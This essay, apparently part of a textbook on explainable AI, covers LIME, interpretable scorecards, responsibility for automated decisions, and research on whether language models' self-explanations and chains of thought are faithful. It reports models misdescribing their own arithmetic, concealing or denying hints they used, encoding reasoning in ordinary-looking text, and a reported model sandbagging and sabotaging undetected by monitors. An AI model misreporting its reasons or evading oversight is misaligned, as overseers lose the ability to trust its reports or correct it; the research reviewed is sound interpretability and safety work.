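3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles her real file. Here the original and the copies one step away get a weight of 1, and copies two steps away get 0.25.
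4. It fits a simple formula, score ≈ a + b × (change in bills) + c × (change in years), choosing a, b and c so that the weighted sum of the squared errors is as small as possible.
5. It reports the features that count most in the formula.

| Unpaid bills | Years at address | Model's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 62 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 71 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 39 | 0.25 |
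| 2 | 4 | 53 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 47 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 55 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 43 | 0.25 |

The real program typically changes many features at once in thousands of random copies. With these nine files, which lie evenly on either side of the original, the arithmetic is short. For the bills, one multiplies each change by its score and its weight, adds up the results, and divides by the weighted sum of the squared changes:

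b = (−1 × 62 + 1 × 42 − 0.25 × 2 × 71 + 0.25 × 2 × 39) ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4) = −36 ÷ 4 = −9

The same calculation for years gives c = 3, and a, the weighted average of all the scores, is 51. So for customers similar to this one, each additional unpaid bill lowers the score by about nine points, and each additional year at the same address raises it by about three. LIME would list the unpaid bills first.

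The formula correctly predicts that paying one bill would get her the contract. It gives a score of 60, and the model would give her 62. The formula also predicts that two more years at the same address would raise her score to 57, which is enough, but the model would give her 55. If she relied on the explanation and waited two years, the operator would refuse her again.

The scores that LIME recorded in its second step contain no such error. A company could use them, without the fitted formula, to follow the Court's suggestion and give an explanation that is exactly true of the model: "With one unpaid bill instead of two, you would have scored 62 and we would have accepted you."

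LIME resembles the recruiter's assistant who explains her decisions from her record, except that LIME can also run experiments. Its formula plays no part in producing the score, so the explanation is not grounded. Peters reports that developers of such explainers say there is typically no direct connection between the features that cause a decision and those given in the explanation. That seems too strong for a method that changes the inputs and records what happens, since this tests what the output depends on. It fits much better with explainers that only look for patterns in past decisions.

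### Naming age when the model uses ethnicity

In Peters's example of the reoffending predictor, the explanation cites age, but the system uses ethnicity. Such a false explanation can still look good. In an invented case, 50 of 100 prisoners belong to an ethnic minority, and the system predicts that only those 50 will reoffend. Forty of them are under 30, and so are ten of the other 50. Anyone who believes that the system picks out everybody under 30 will predict its output correctly for 80 of the 100 prisoners, made up of 40 young ones from the minority and 40 older ones from the majority.

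The explanation therefore matches the output for 80 prisoners out of 100, but it gives the wrong cause for all of them. It would comfortably beat chance, as Zerilli requires. But a prisoner who believes the explanation will not complain of ethnic discrimination, even though he should.

LIME would probably avoid this mistake if ethnicity were one of the inputs. It would change a prisoner's age while leaving his ethnicity alone, and the prediction would stay the same. The mistake is more likely with an explainer that learns from the system's past predictions, in which young prisoners mostly belong to the minority. A system that never receives ethnicity may still infer it from addresses. LIME would then correctly list the address, but would not show that it stands in for ethnicity. Some of the altered copies also describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years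 of convictions. A company that wanted to hide discrimination could try to build a system that recognises such copies and treats them fairly.

### Rudin's case for models that need no explainer

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should stop attaching explainers to black boxes. Peters quotes her argument that if an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A less faithful explanation may be wrong about some cases, and because the model is opaque, the people who rely on the explanation can't check which ones. Rudin would instead use models that people can read directly, and she doubts that these are always less accurate.

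For the phone contract, such a model could be a scorecard that starts at 60 points, subtracts 10 for every unpaid bill and adds 3 for every year at the address. The customer with two unpaid bills and three years at her address gets 49, and the operator refuses her. The calculation is itself the explanation, as it was with MYCIN.

Defenders of attached explainers reply that an approximate explanation can still be useful. If LIME indicates that an image classifier recognises an acoustic guitar by its bridge and fretboard, an engineer has some evidence that the classifier uses the right features. The customer got good advice about her unpaid bill from a formula that was off by two points. Rudin also overlooks explanations that are exact but cover only one case, such as that one fewer unpaid bill would have brought the score to 62.

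These replies are convincing for engineers looking for faults and for customers who want to know what to change. They are much less convincing for someone asking whether a company has treated her lawfully, because the approximation may be wrong in the very cases where the company discriminates. When a decision matters to the person and a readable model does about as well, Rudin's recommendation to use the readable model seems right. A black box would need to be considerably more accurate to justify using it.

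A readable model alone would not have helped CK, though. "Equal weighting" is about the simplest scoring method there is, and her problem was that the company had apparently used something else. A scorecard also has the same limitation as MYCIN's rules, because it shows that an unpaid bill lowers the score by ten points but not why it should.

### Whose reasons are they?

Even if CK received a correct list of the data that lowered her score, it would be unclear whose reasons the list contained. The phone operator's motivating reason for refusing her was that the score was too low, which is true but tells her almost nothing. Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score but did not refuse her the contract, so each company can honestly refer her to the other for an explanation.

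*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the system itself can have motivating reasons in a loose sense, meaning information that helped determine its output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. An explanation should cite the most relevant of this information and leave out anything that didn't contribute, since including it would be confabulation. This use of "reasons" is reasonable, but nobody can blame a scoring model, and the paper is mainly concerned with the person who receives the model's reasons.

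Baum and colleagues imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses a system to rank job applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and sex. If it also rejects her automatically, nobody has made the decision. The developers may have been unable to foresee this outcome, and may even have built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues think April should still be able to hold someone responsible, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, because people set up the system that harmed her. They also think a manager who expects blame will take more care. They therefore want a person such as Herbert to make the final decision, with the system only making recommendations, except where the stakes are very low or there is no time.

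Putting Herbert in charge is not enough, because people are directly responsible for an action only under descriptions they are in a position to know. If someone turns on a light and, because of an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Likewise, if Herbert follows the advice of an accredited system, he knows he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. He could know it if he had the system's reasons. Even if these were only her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college was a historically Black one and become suspicious.

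In a second version, Herbert has already placed April among his top three for her experience, her grades from Yale and her foreign language, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. When the system agrees with him, he does not need it. Baum and colleagues conclude that a recommendation without reasons either is pointless or prevents Herbert from being responsible for the result.

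This is slightly overstated, since a second opinion can be useful even when it agrees with the first. They also concede that Herbert could sometimes rely on his own track record and the system's. But they are right that he can't answer for a judgement if he has no idea what it is based on, which is their main point.

However, the argument works only if the explanation is accurate and Herbert reads it. If an attached explainer lists April as likely to leave soon, when her race determined the ranking, he will reject her with a clear conscience. By the standard of Baum and colleagues, he will not be responsible for discriminating against her, so the false explanation reopens the responsibility gap it was supposed to close. If Herbert has forty files to get through and the system is usually right, he may also approve its recommendations without reading the reasons, in which case the company will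 have someone to blame even though no one really made the decision.

### What the institution adds

An institution that is accountable for a decision can make up for some of this. When a company bases a contract decision on automated processing alone, the GDPR generally gives people the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. A court can obtain the formula and compare it with what the company told the customer, which neither she nor Herbert could do. If the comparison shows that the model uses ethnicity, the company can withdraw the model. This gives a stated reason some influence over later decisions. Peters found no such influence between an explainer and its black box.

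The company also has to adopt the reason as its own. "The model subtracts nine points for an unpaid bill" only describes a program. If the company says "we refuse people who have two unpaid bills", it has stated a policy, and customers and judges can ask why two old bills should keep someone from a €10 contract. The company then has to justify the rule. MYCIN could print its rules, but printing them did not justify them.

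In CK's case this pressure worked slowly. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself and the judgment of the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. That judgment only interpreted the law, so the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her.

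## An addition and an exam hint: stated reasons compared with causes

A court can compare a company's explanation with its scoring formula because somebody wrote the formula. A language model, however, learns how to add two numbers during training, so researchers have to reconstruct its procedure from its activations. In one well-known case, their reconstruction differs from the model's own account.

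### What Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight commercial model of their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens".

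Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found a different one in the network. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining numbers near 36 and near 60 to get a result near 92. A second path, running at the same time, computes only the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

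Neither path carries a 1. A child needs the carried 1 to get from eight tens to nine, but here the estimate of the sum already includes that extra ten. The estimate can also be quite rough, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to any value between 90 and 100.

### How the researchers traced it

Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because each tends to have many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore worked with an imitation of the network that is easier to interpret.

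1. They trained a second network to reproduce what certain parts of each layer compute, using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name. To label the ones involved in addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.
2. For the prompt under study, they added correction terms wherever the imitation differed from the original, and copied the original's attention patterns unchanged.
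3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then removed the weak contributions and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram of the computation called an attribution graph.
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or exchanged groups of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They had fixed the labels and groups before they measured these effects.

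The last step matters most because the graph describes the imitation, which could be getting the same results by other means than the model does. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still 9, and the last digit was 8, as it would be for 9 plus 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 worked less neatly, since the model answered 91, whereas 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

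The feature for "a 6 and a 9" was also active in a task that didn't ask for a sum. The model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature is involved in addition.

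The evidence that the model uses these two paths is stronger than the evidence that it uses nothing else. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They say that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Because they held the attention patterns fixed, the graphs do not explain why the model draws on one part of the text rather than another. The graphs also do not explain how it recognises that a journal citation calls for a sum. The researchers could have missed another path that does something like carrying.

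Studies of other models leave that possibility open. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for a "carry the one" variable inside a Llama model by swapping activations between sums with and without a carry. The variable at first seemed to appear in the middle layers, but the test failed completely on random pairs of sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for different digit positions and suggests that separate mechanisms handle the carry. So "carried the 1" might be more accurate for some other model, but these studies don't show that it is true of Haiku.

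### Did the model misreport, or answer another question?

Lindsey and colleagues treat the exchange as a simple case of a model lacking insight into one of its own abilities. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this may happen because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance. If so, the model gave the account that anybody would give, as did the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings. This seems likely, but the researchers traced only how the model arrived at "95", so their graph doesn't show where its explanation came from.

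A more charitable interpretation is that "How did you get that?" is often a request to show that the answer is right, as when a teacher asks to see the working. The model's reply does this, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. In the terms used for the recruiter, it gives a normative reason for the answer but leaves out how the model reached it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people treat self-explanations in general this way, as arguments to assess for themselves rather than as reports of a process.

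The charitable reading does not account for the words "I" and "carried". If a pupil copies 95 from her neighbour and then tells the teacher that she carried the 1, she has said something false, even if the arithmetic is correct. The model's reply is partly true, because it did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But there is no evidence that it carried the 1.

To help decide between the two interpretations, a researcher could describe both procedures, explain that she is not asking for a proof, and ask which procedure the model used. If it still chose carrying, the charitable interpretation would look much weaker. If it chose correctly, she would need to check that it wasn't repeating something from its training data about language models. She could, for instance, alter one of the paths and see whether the model's account changed too. Separate experiments test whether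 a model can report what researchers have put into its activations.

Tests of behaviour alone would probably not have caught the mistake in the model's explanation. Carrying and the two-path method give the same answer whenever both work, so they differ only in their errors. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more. A poor estimate of size could make the answer ten too high or ten too low in any sum. A model that reliably adds two-digit numbers makes too few errors for anyone to notice the pattern. Its explanation matches its behaviour on such sums, and is faithful in that thin sense, but the process it describes did not produce the answer.

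This is harmless if a user only wants the sum, but the explanation would mislead her if she used it to predict where the model will fail. The school method works for numbers of any length, so she might expect the model to add twelve-digit numbers as reliably as shorter ones. Combining a rough estimate with a last digit gives her no reason to expect that.

A true account might not have helped her much either. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an addition mechanism that represents numbers on several circles at once, with periods from 2 to 100. On the circle with period 5, the number 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19, and the circle with period 20 distinguishes them. None of these computations gives the answer alone. Even "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit" would be a simplification, and a person asking a quick question would probably prefer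 to hear the school method.

### Reasons written before the answer

Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain is part of the input when the model writes its answer, so it can help cause the answer and could be the reasoning itself rather than a report of it. But a model can also write a plausible argument for an answer that something else determined.

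Lindsey and colleagues found both in Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did compute the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, although the researchers concede they could have missed one.

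In a third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5, so that the next step of its "calculation" would arrive at 4. When the researchers suppressed the features for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, the chain of thought changed to arrive at the new one. In the square root problem, the model kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

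The cosine of 23,423 (in radians) happens to be about 0.755, so 0.8 is a fair approximation. A reader who checked that step with a calculator would have found it roughly correct but still been wrong about where the number came from.

Lindsey and colleagues call these examples somewhat artificial, and they began with a clear guess about what they would find. They could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer. To find out how common such reasoning is, researchers need a test they can run thousands of times without looking inside the network.

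### A hint on the exam paper

Turpin and colleagues introduced such a test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompt towards a particular answer, for example by presenting the answer as an expert's opinion or by setting up a pattern in the position of the answers. Models followed the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it. This account of their work comes from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who repeated a later version of the test on newer models. It runs as follows:

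1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer, say C.
3. Keep the case only if the model has now switched to C. If it stays with B or moves to D, the hint did not have its intended effect.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the fraction of kept cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint. The second version of the question is a counterfactual of the first, so the researcher knows something about the cause of the answer without examining the network's internals. The design resembles the stockings experiment, with the hint in place of the position on the table, but the hint is plainly visible and the model could easily have mentioned it.

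Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a reader who took length as a sign of honesty would be misled. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that made them exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

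*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier research in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one. These denials go further than omitting the hint, and are hard to explain as attempts to be brief.

### Higher rates on newer models, and what they measure

In early 2026, Young tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions. Most of the models were newer than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. The hints changed the answer to the intended wrong one in 10,276 cases, not counting a sixth kind of hint that only rearranged the options. By Young's main measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81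 per cent.

These figures don't show that newer models are more candid, even though they are much better than the earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8 per cent in Young's and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young's suggested explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his measure accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

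In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in several ways and showed how much the results depend on the measure. In the strict method, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. In the looser one, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and three other language models voted on the chains in which it found none.

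| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, strict method | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|
| It chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give C as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed C | 79.4% | 88.4% |

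The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the strict judge did not count his opinion as a stated reason. In its chain of thought, a model might write that a professor favours C, go through the biology, and conclude that the biology supports C as well. The looser method counts this as an acknowledgement. The strict standard is better for finding out why the model abandoned B, because the chain of thought presents the professor's agreement as a coincidence when his opinion actually caused the change.

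The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the looser method and seventh by the strict one. Young did not have people label a sample by hand, so it is uncertain how often either method is right. Quoting any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model would be a mistake.

The design also has a gap because Young assessed only the chains in which the hint had changed the answer. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in 300 of 1,000 cases and cites the hint as its reason in 225 (75 per cent) of them. If it also cites the hint in 525 of the other 700 cases, it cites hints at the same rate whether or not they changed its answer, so a citation is no evidence that the hint affected the answer. One would need both rates to learn whether the reports are grounded.

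Some of the switches may also be due to chance. A model that was about equally likely to answer B or C might have switched to C because of any extra sentence. Hints changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the model, which seems too many for chance to explain. Even so, running each question several times without a hint would have shown how many switches to subtract.

The differences between hints are probably more informative than the averages. Models were least likely to acknowledge that they had agreed with an expert or with their own supposed earlier answer, and most likely to acknowledge using something illicit. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. When a hint contradicts the model's own working, the chain of thought has to resolve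 the conflict, but a hint that agrees with the working can go unmentioned. This would make ordinary bias hard to detect, because a recruiter's prejudice tends to agree with some respectable consideration in the file, and nothing then forces her to mention it.

Young also compared the chains with the models' final answers. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains and about 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress what they have recognised. But the prompt asked them only to select one option, so many answers may have omitted the hint because no explanation was requested. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn of the hint.

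*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) provides another kind of evidence, for a more recent commercial model. It examined cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. Some of the questions came with a false suggestion, for example that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer, its written steps remained very similar, and only its final statement of what the answer rested on was different. Of the models tested, only the older GPT-4o wrote reasoning that changed detectably along with its answer. If nearly the same steps precede both "yes" and "no", they can hardly be what decided the answer, although a measure of similarity may miss one small word that did.

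### When the model needs the text

The main reply to the hint experiments is that they examine chains of thought where the model needs them least. A model can take an answer from a hint without writing out any reasoning. But a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in succession before it must produce the next token. If a long calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

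*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes this reply to Emmons and colleagues and to Sydney Von Arx, who noted in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This is plausible. If a model can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the partial products, those products must appear in the text in some form, and they help cause the result.

Researchers can test whether a model needs its chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut chains short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. The steps written after that point play no part in reaching the answer, even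 if each one is valid.

Still, a text that a model needs doesn't necessarily state the model's reasons. Levy and colleagues, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, argue that a chain of thought may be best understood as an "externalized computational state" rather than as communication. Someone doing a sum on scrap paper writes a small 1 above the tens column as a reminder to herself. She may need the mark even if a reader would learn almost nothing from it. Young mentions research by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can even encode their reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader.

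In the cosine problem, the model wrote 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, so the written step may well have contributed to the final answer. But the model chose that step to fit the user's suggestion. To show that a chain of thought states the model's reasons, one would have to show that the answer depends on the considerations in the text, which can be tested by altering the text. One would also have to show that the model did not select those considerations to suit the answer, which can be tested by altering the hint.

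By this standard, a chain of thought sometimes states the model's reasons, most credibly in long calculations where nothing outside the problem affects the answer. The reply is much less reassuring about decisions like the recruiter's. A model can reject an application in a single word, without intermediate results, so it doesn't need its paragraph about "too little experience" to reach a verdict.

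The paragraph may still influence the verdict. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a model to explain itself can change what it decides. They regard this as an obstacle to faithful explanation, because the decision and the explanation are no longer separate. But it could also be an advantage, because if writing about experience first makes the model give it more weight, the stated reason has begun to regulate the decision.

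### Unfaithful but still useful

A chain of thought can fail as an explanation and still alert a reader to a problem. Suppose the hiring model writes "The applicant is 58", then two paragraphs about experience, then "Reject", and gives experience as the only reason. If age caused the rejection, the explanation is unfaithful, but the mention of age still gives an inspector good reason to test the model with younger applicants. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that chains of thought can remain highly informative despite being unfaithful. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it requires only that signs of trouble appear in the text often enough for an observer to find them.

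Monitorability can also be lost. In March 2026 it looked fairly secure, because models could hardly control what they wrote in their chains of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which models were told, for example, to reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3 per cent of 10,000-character chains, which OpenAI found encouraging.

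Half a year later, OpenAI released a model that does worse in this respect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a blunter phrase from the model's technical documentation, "a substantial decrease".

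OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. It found no evidence that the model conceals messages in innocent-looking text. But it concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

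## Concepts planted inside a language model

To check Haiku's explanation of its sum, researchers first had to work out how it had added the numbers, and attempts like this fail for most prompts. Concept injection avoids this problem because the researcher knows in advance what the model should report. She adds a pattern she has chosen to the model's activations, asks the model whether it notices anything, and compares its answer with what she planted.

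### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models in this way. For the concept "bread", the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer, at the last token before its answer begins.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remaining list of numbers, called a vector, represents what is particular to bread.
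3. Start an unrelated conversation. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the vector to its activations at the same layer: h′ = h + α × v. Here h stands for the original activations, v for the vector and α for the strength of the injection.
5. Repeat the conversation without adding anything, as a control.

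The model reads the same text with and without the injection, and that text never mentions bread. If the model reports a thought about bread only when the researcher has injected one, the injection must have caused the report.

However, the vector also makes the model more likely to write "bread". The model could then read the word back and conclude that someone had planted it, as any reader of the transcript could. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly, and stayed coherent.

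### Success in one trial out of five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was planted at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials.

The models usually failed to detect an injection that was too weak, and one that was too strong made them ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes a model's reply denied the injection while showing its effects. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

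To test whether the vectors simply made the models more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this gave it a chance to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still claimed to detect a thought in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

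The models also described their supposed experiences in detail. With "constellations" injected, Opus 4.1 wrote of Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly". The experiment can confirm only that the model detected something and named it correctly, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up the rest. The question also has to be quite specific. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, just two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

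### A word put in the model's mouth

Another of his experiments is about claims of intention. Some services let a user write part of the model's reply, and the model then continues as if it had written those words.

1. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind.
2. He did not let it answer, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. He asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically said that it was an accident.
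4. He ran the conversation again, this time adding the "bread" vector to the activations over the original sentence, before the filled-in word. The model was now significantly less likely to disown the word. When it accepted the word, it made up an explanation of why it had thought of bread.

He tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the matching concept reduced the disavowals more than planting an unrelated one. Planting it afterwards, during the question about whether the word was an accident, had no such effect. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, earlier than the best layer in the first experiment. The model may therefore use different mechanisms to detect a planted concept and to recognise its own words.

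The conversation was the same in both versions, and only the earlier activations differed. The model's answer that it had meant the word therefore depended partly on what the network had computed before the word appeared, and not only on rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said.

The claim was still false, because the experimenter had chosen the word. The model seems to check whether a word fits what it was already prepared to say, and the injection changed the result of that check. Normally the check should be a fair guide to whether a reply was the model's own. But it doesn't show why the model was prepared to give that reply, and the model's invented explanations suggest that it often can't identify the reason.

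People in the choice-blindness experiments accepted a face they had turned down. The model usually did better by disowning the word, but after the experimenter altered its earlier activations, it defended a choice it had never made, much as those people did. In one example, it withdrew its explanation for "bread" as bizarre.

Random words are easy to recognise as out of place, so these results may not carry over to ordinary decisions. If someone changed a hiring model's answer from "Invite" to "Reject", the model would have to detect that a normal answer was not its own. It might fail, especially if it had nearly rejected the applicant.

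### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large models with published weights. They used 821 concepts and counted only coherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer for naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
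| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The naming rates are a closer comparison with Claude's 20 per cent than the much higher detection rates, because Claude had to name the concept as well as detect it. There were also few control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would have about a one-in-five chance of completing 30 of them without a false alarm.

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts, and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. The right name comes later, because the injection keeps pushing the model towards that word.

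Three further experiments support this. When the researchers put the right word into the model's earlier reply, its ability to name the concept improved more than its ability to detect the injection. When they stopped injecting before Qwen began to answer, it detected injected thoughts about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at the middle or later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the layers. If Qwen had identified the concept at the start, we would not expect its correct guesses to take longer.

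Their controls also show how easily this test can mislead. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where Qwen claimed to detect a thought in itself more often than it said "yes" to the control questions, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29 per cent of trials and agreed in 16.3 per cent of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The difference shows some real detection, but the raw rate of "yes" answers overstates it.

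In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a model can retain information about an injected concept after the injection stops. They injected a concept into Qwen-32B during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a list of nine. Its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right concept, out of a maximum of about 3.2. Because the injection was no longer pushing the model towards a word, the model must have drawn on traces in its earlier activations. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such traces can influence an answer without the model recognising them as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues leave open whether detecting an injected concept and identifying it involve the same mechanism.

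### Why the usual answer is no

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model with published weights, detects injected concepts in two stages. First, some features in the layers soon after the injection, called "evidence carriers", respond to disturbances. These then suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise make the model answer no.

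Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. That would explain how a model can correctly say that a concept was planted and still have to guess which one. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald inferred from behaviour.

The model acquires this ability late in training. Before developers trained it to act as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not the researchers had injected one. In another model, OLMo, the false alarms nearly disappeared only after training on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Training the model to imitate good answers did not have this effect.

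Assistant training also seems to hide some of a model's ability to detect planted concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. So if a chatbot says it notices nothing, that is weak evidence that there is nothing to notice. Training can also improve self-reports directly.

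### A signal that never reaches the answer

Smaller models did much worse in an August 2026 study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara altered the computation of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. None of the models did better than chance in over 78,000 measurements. They scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

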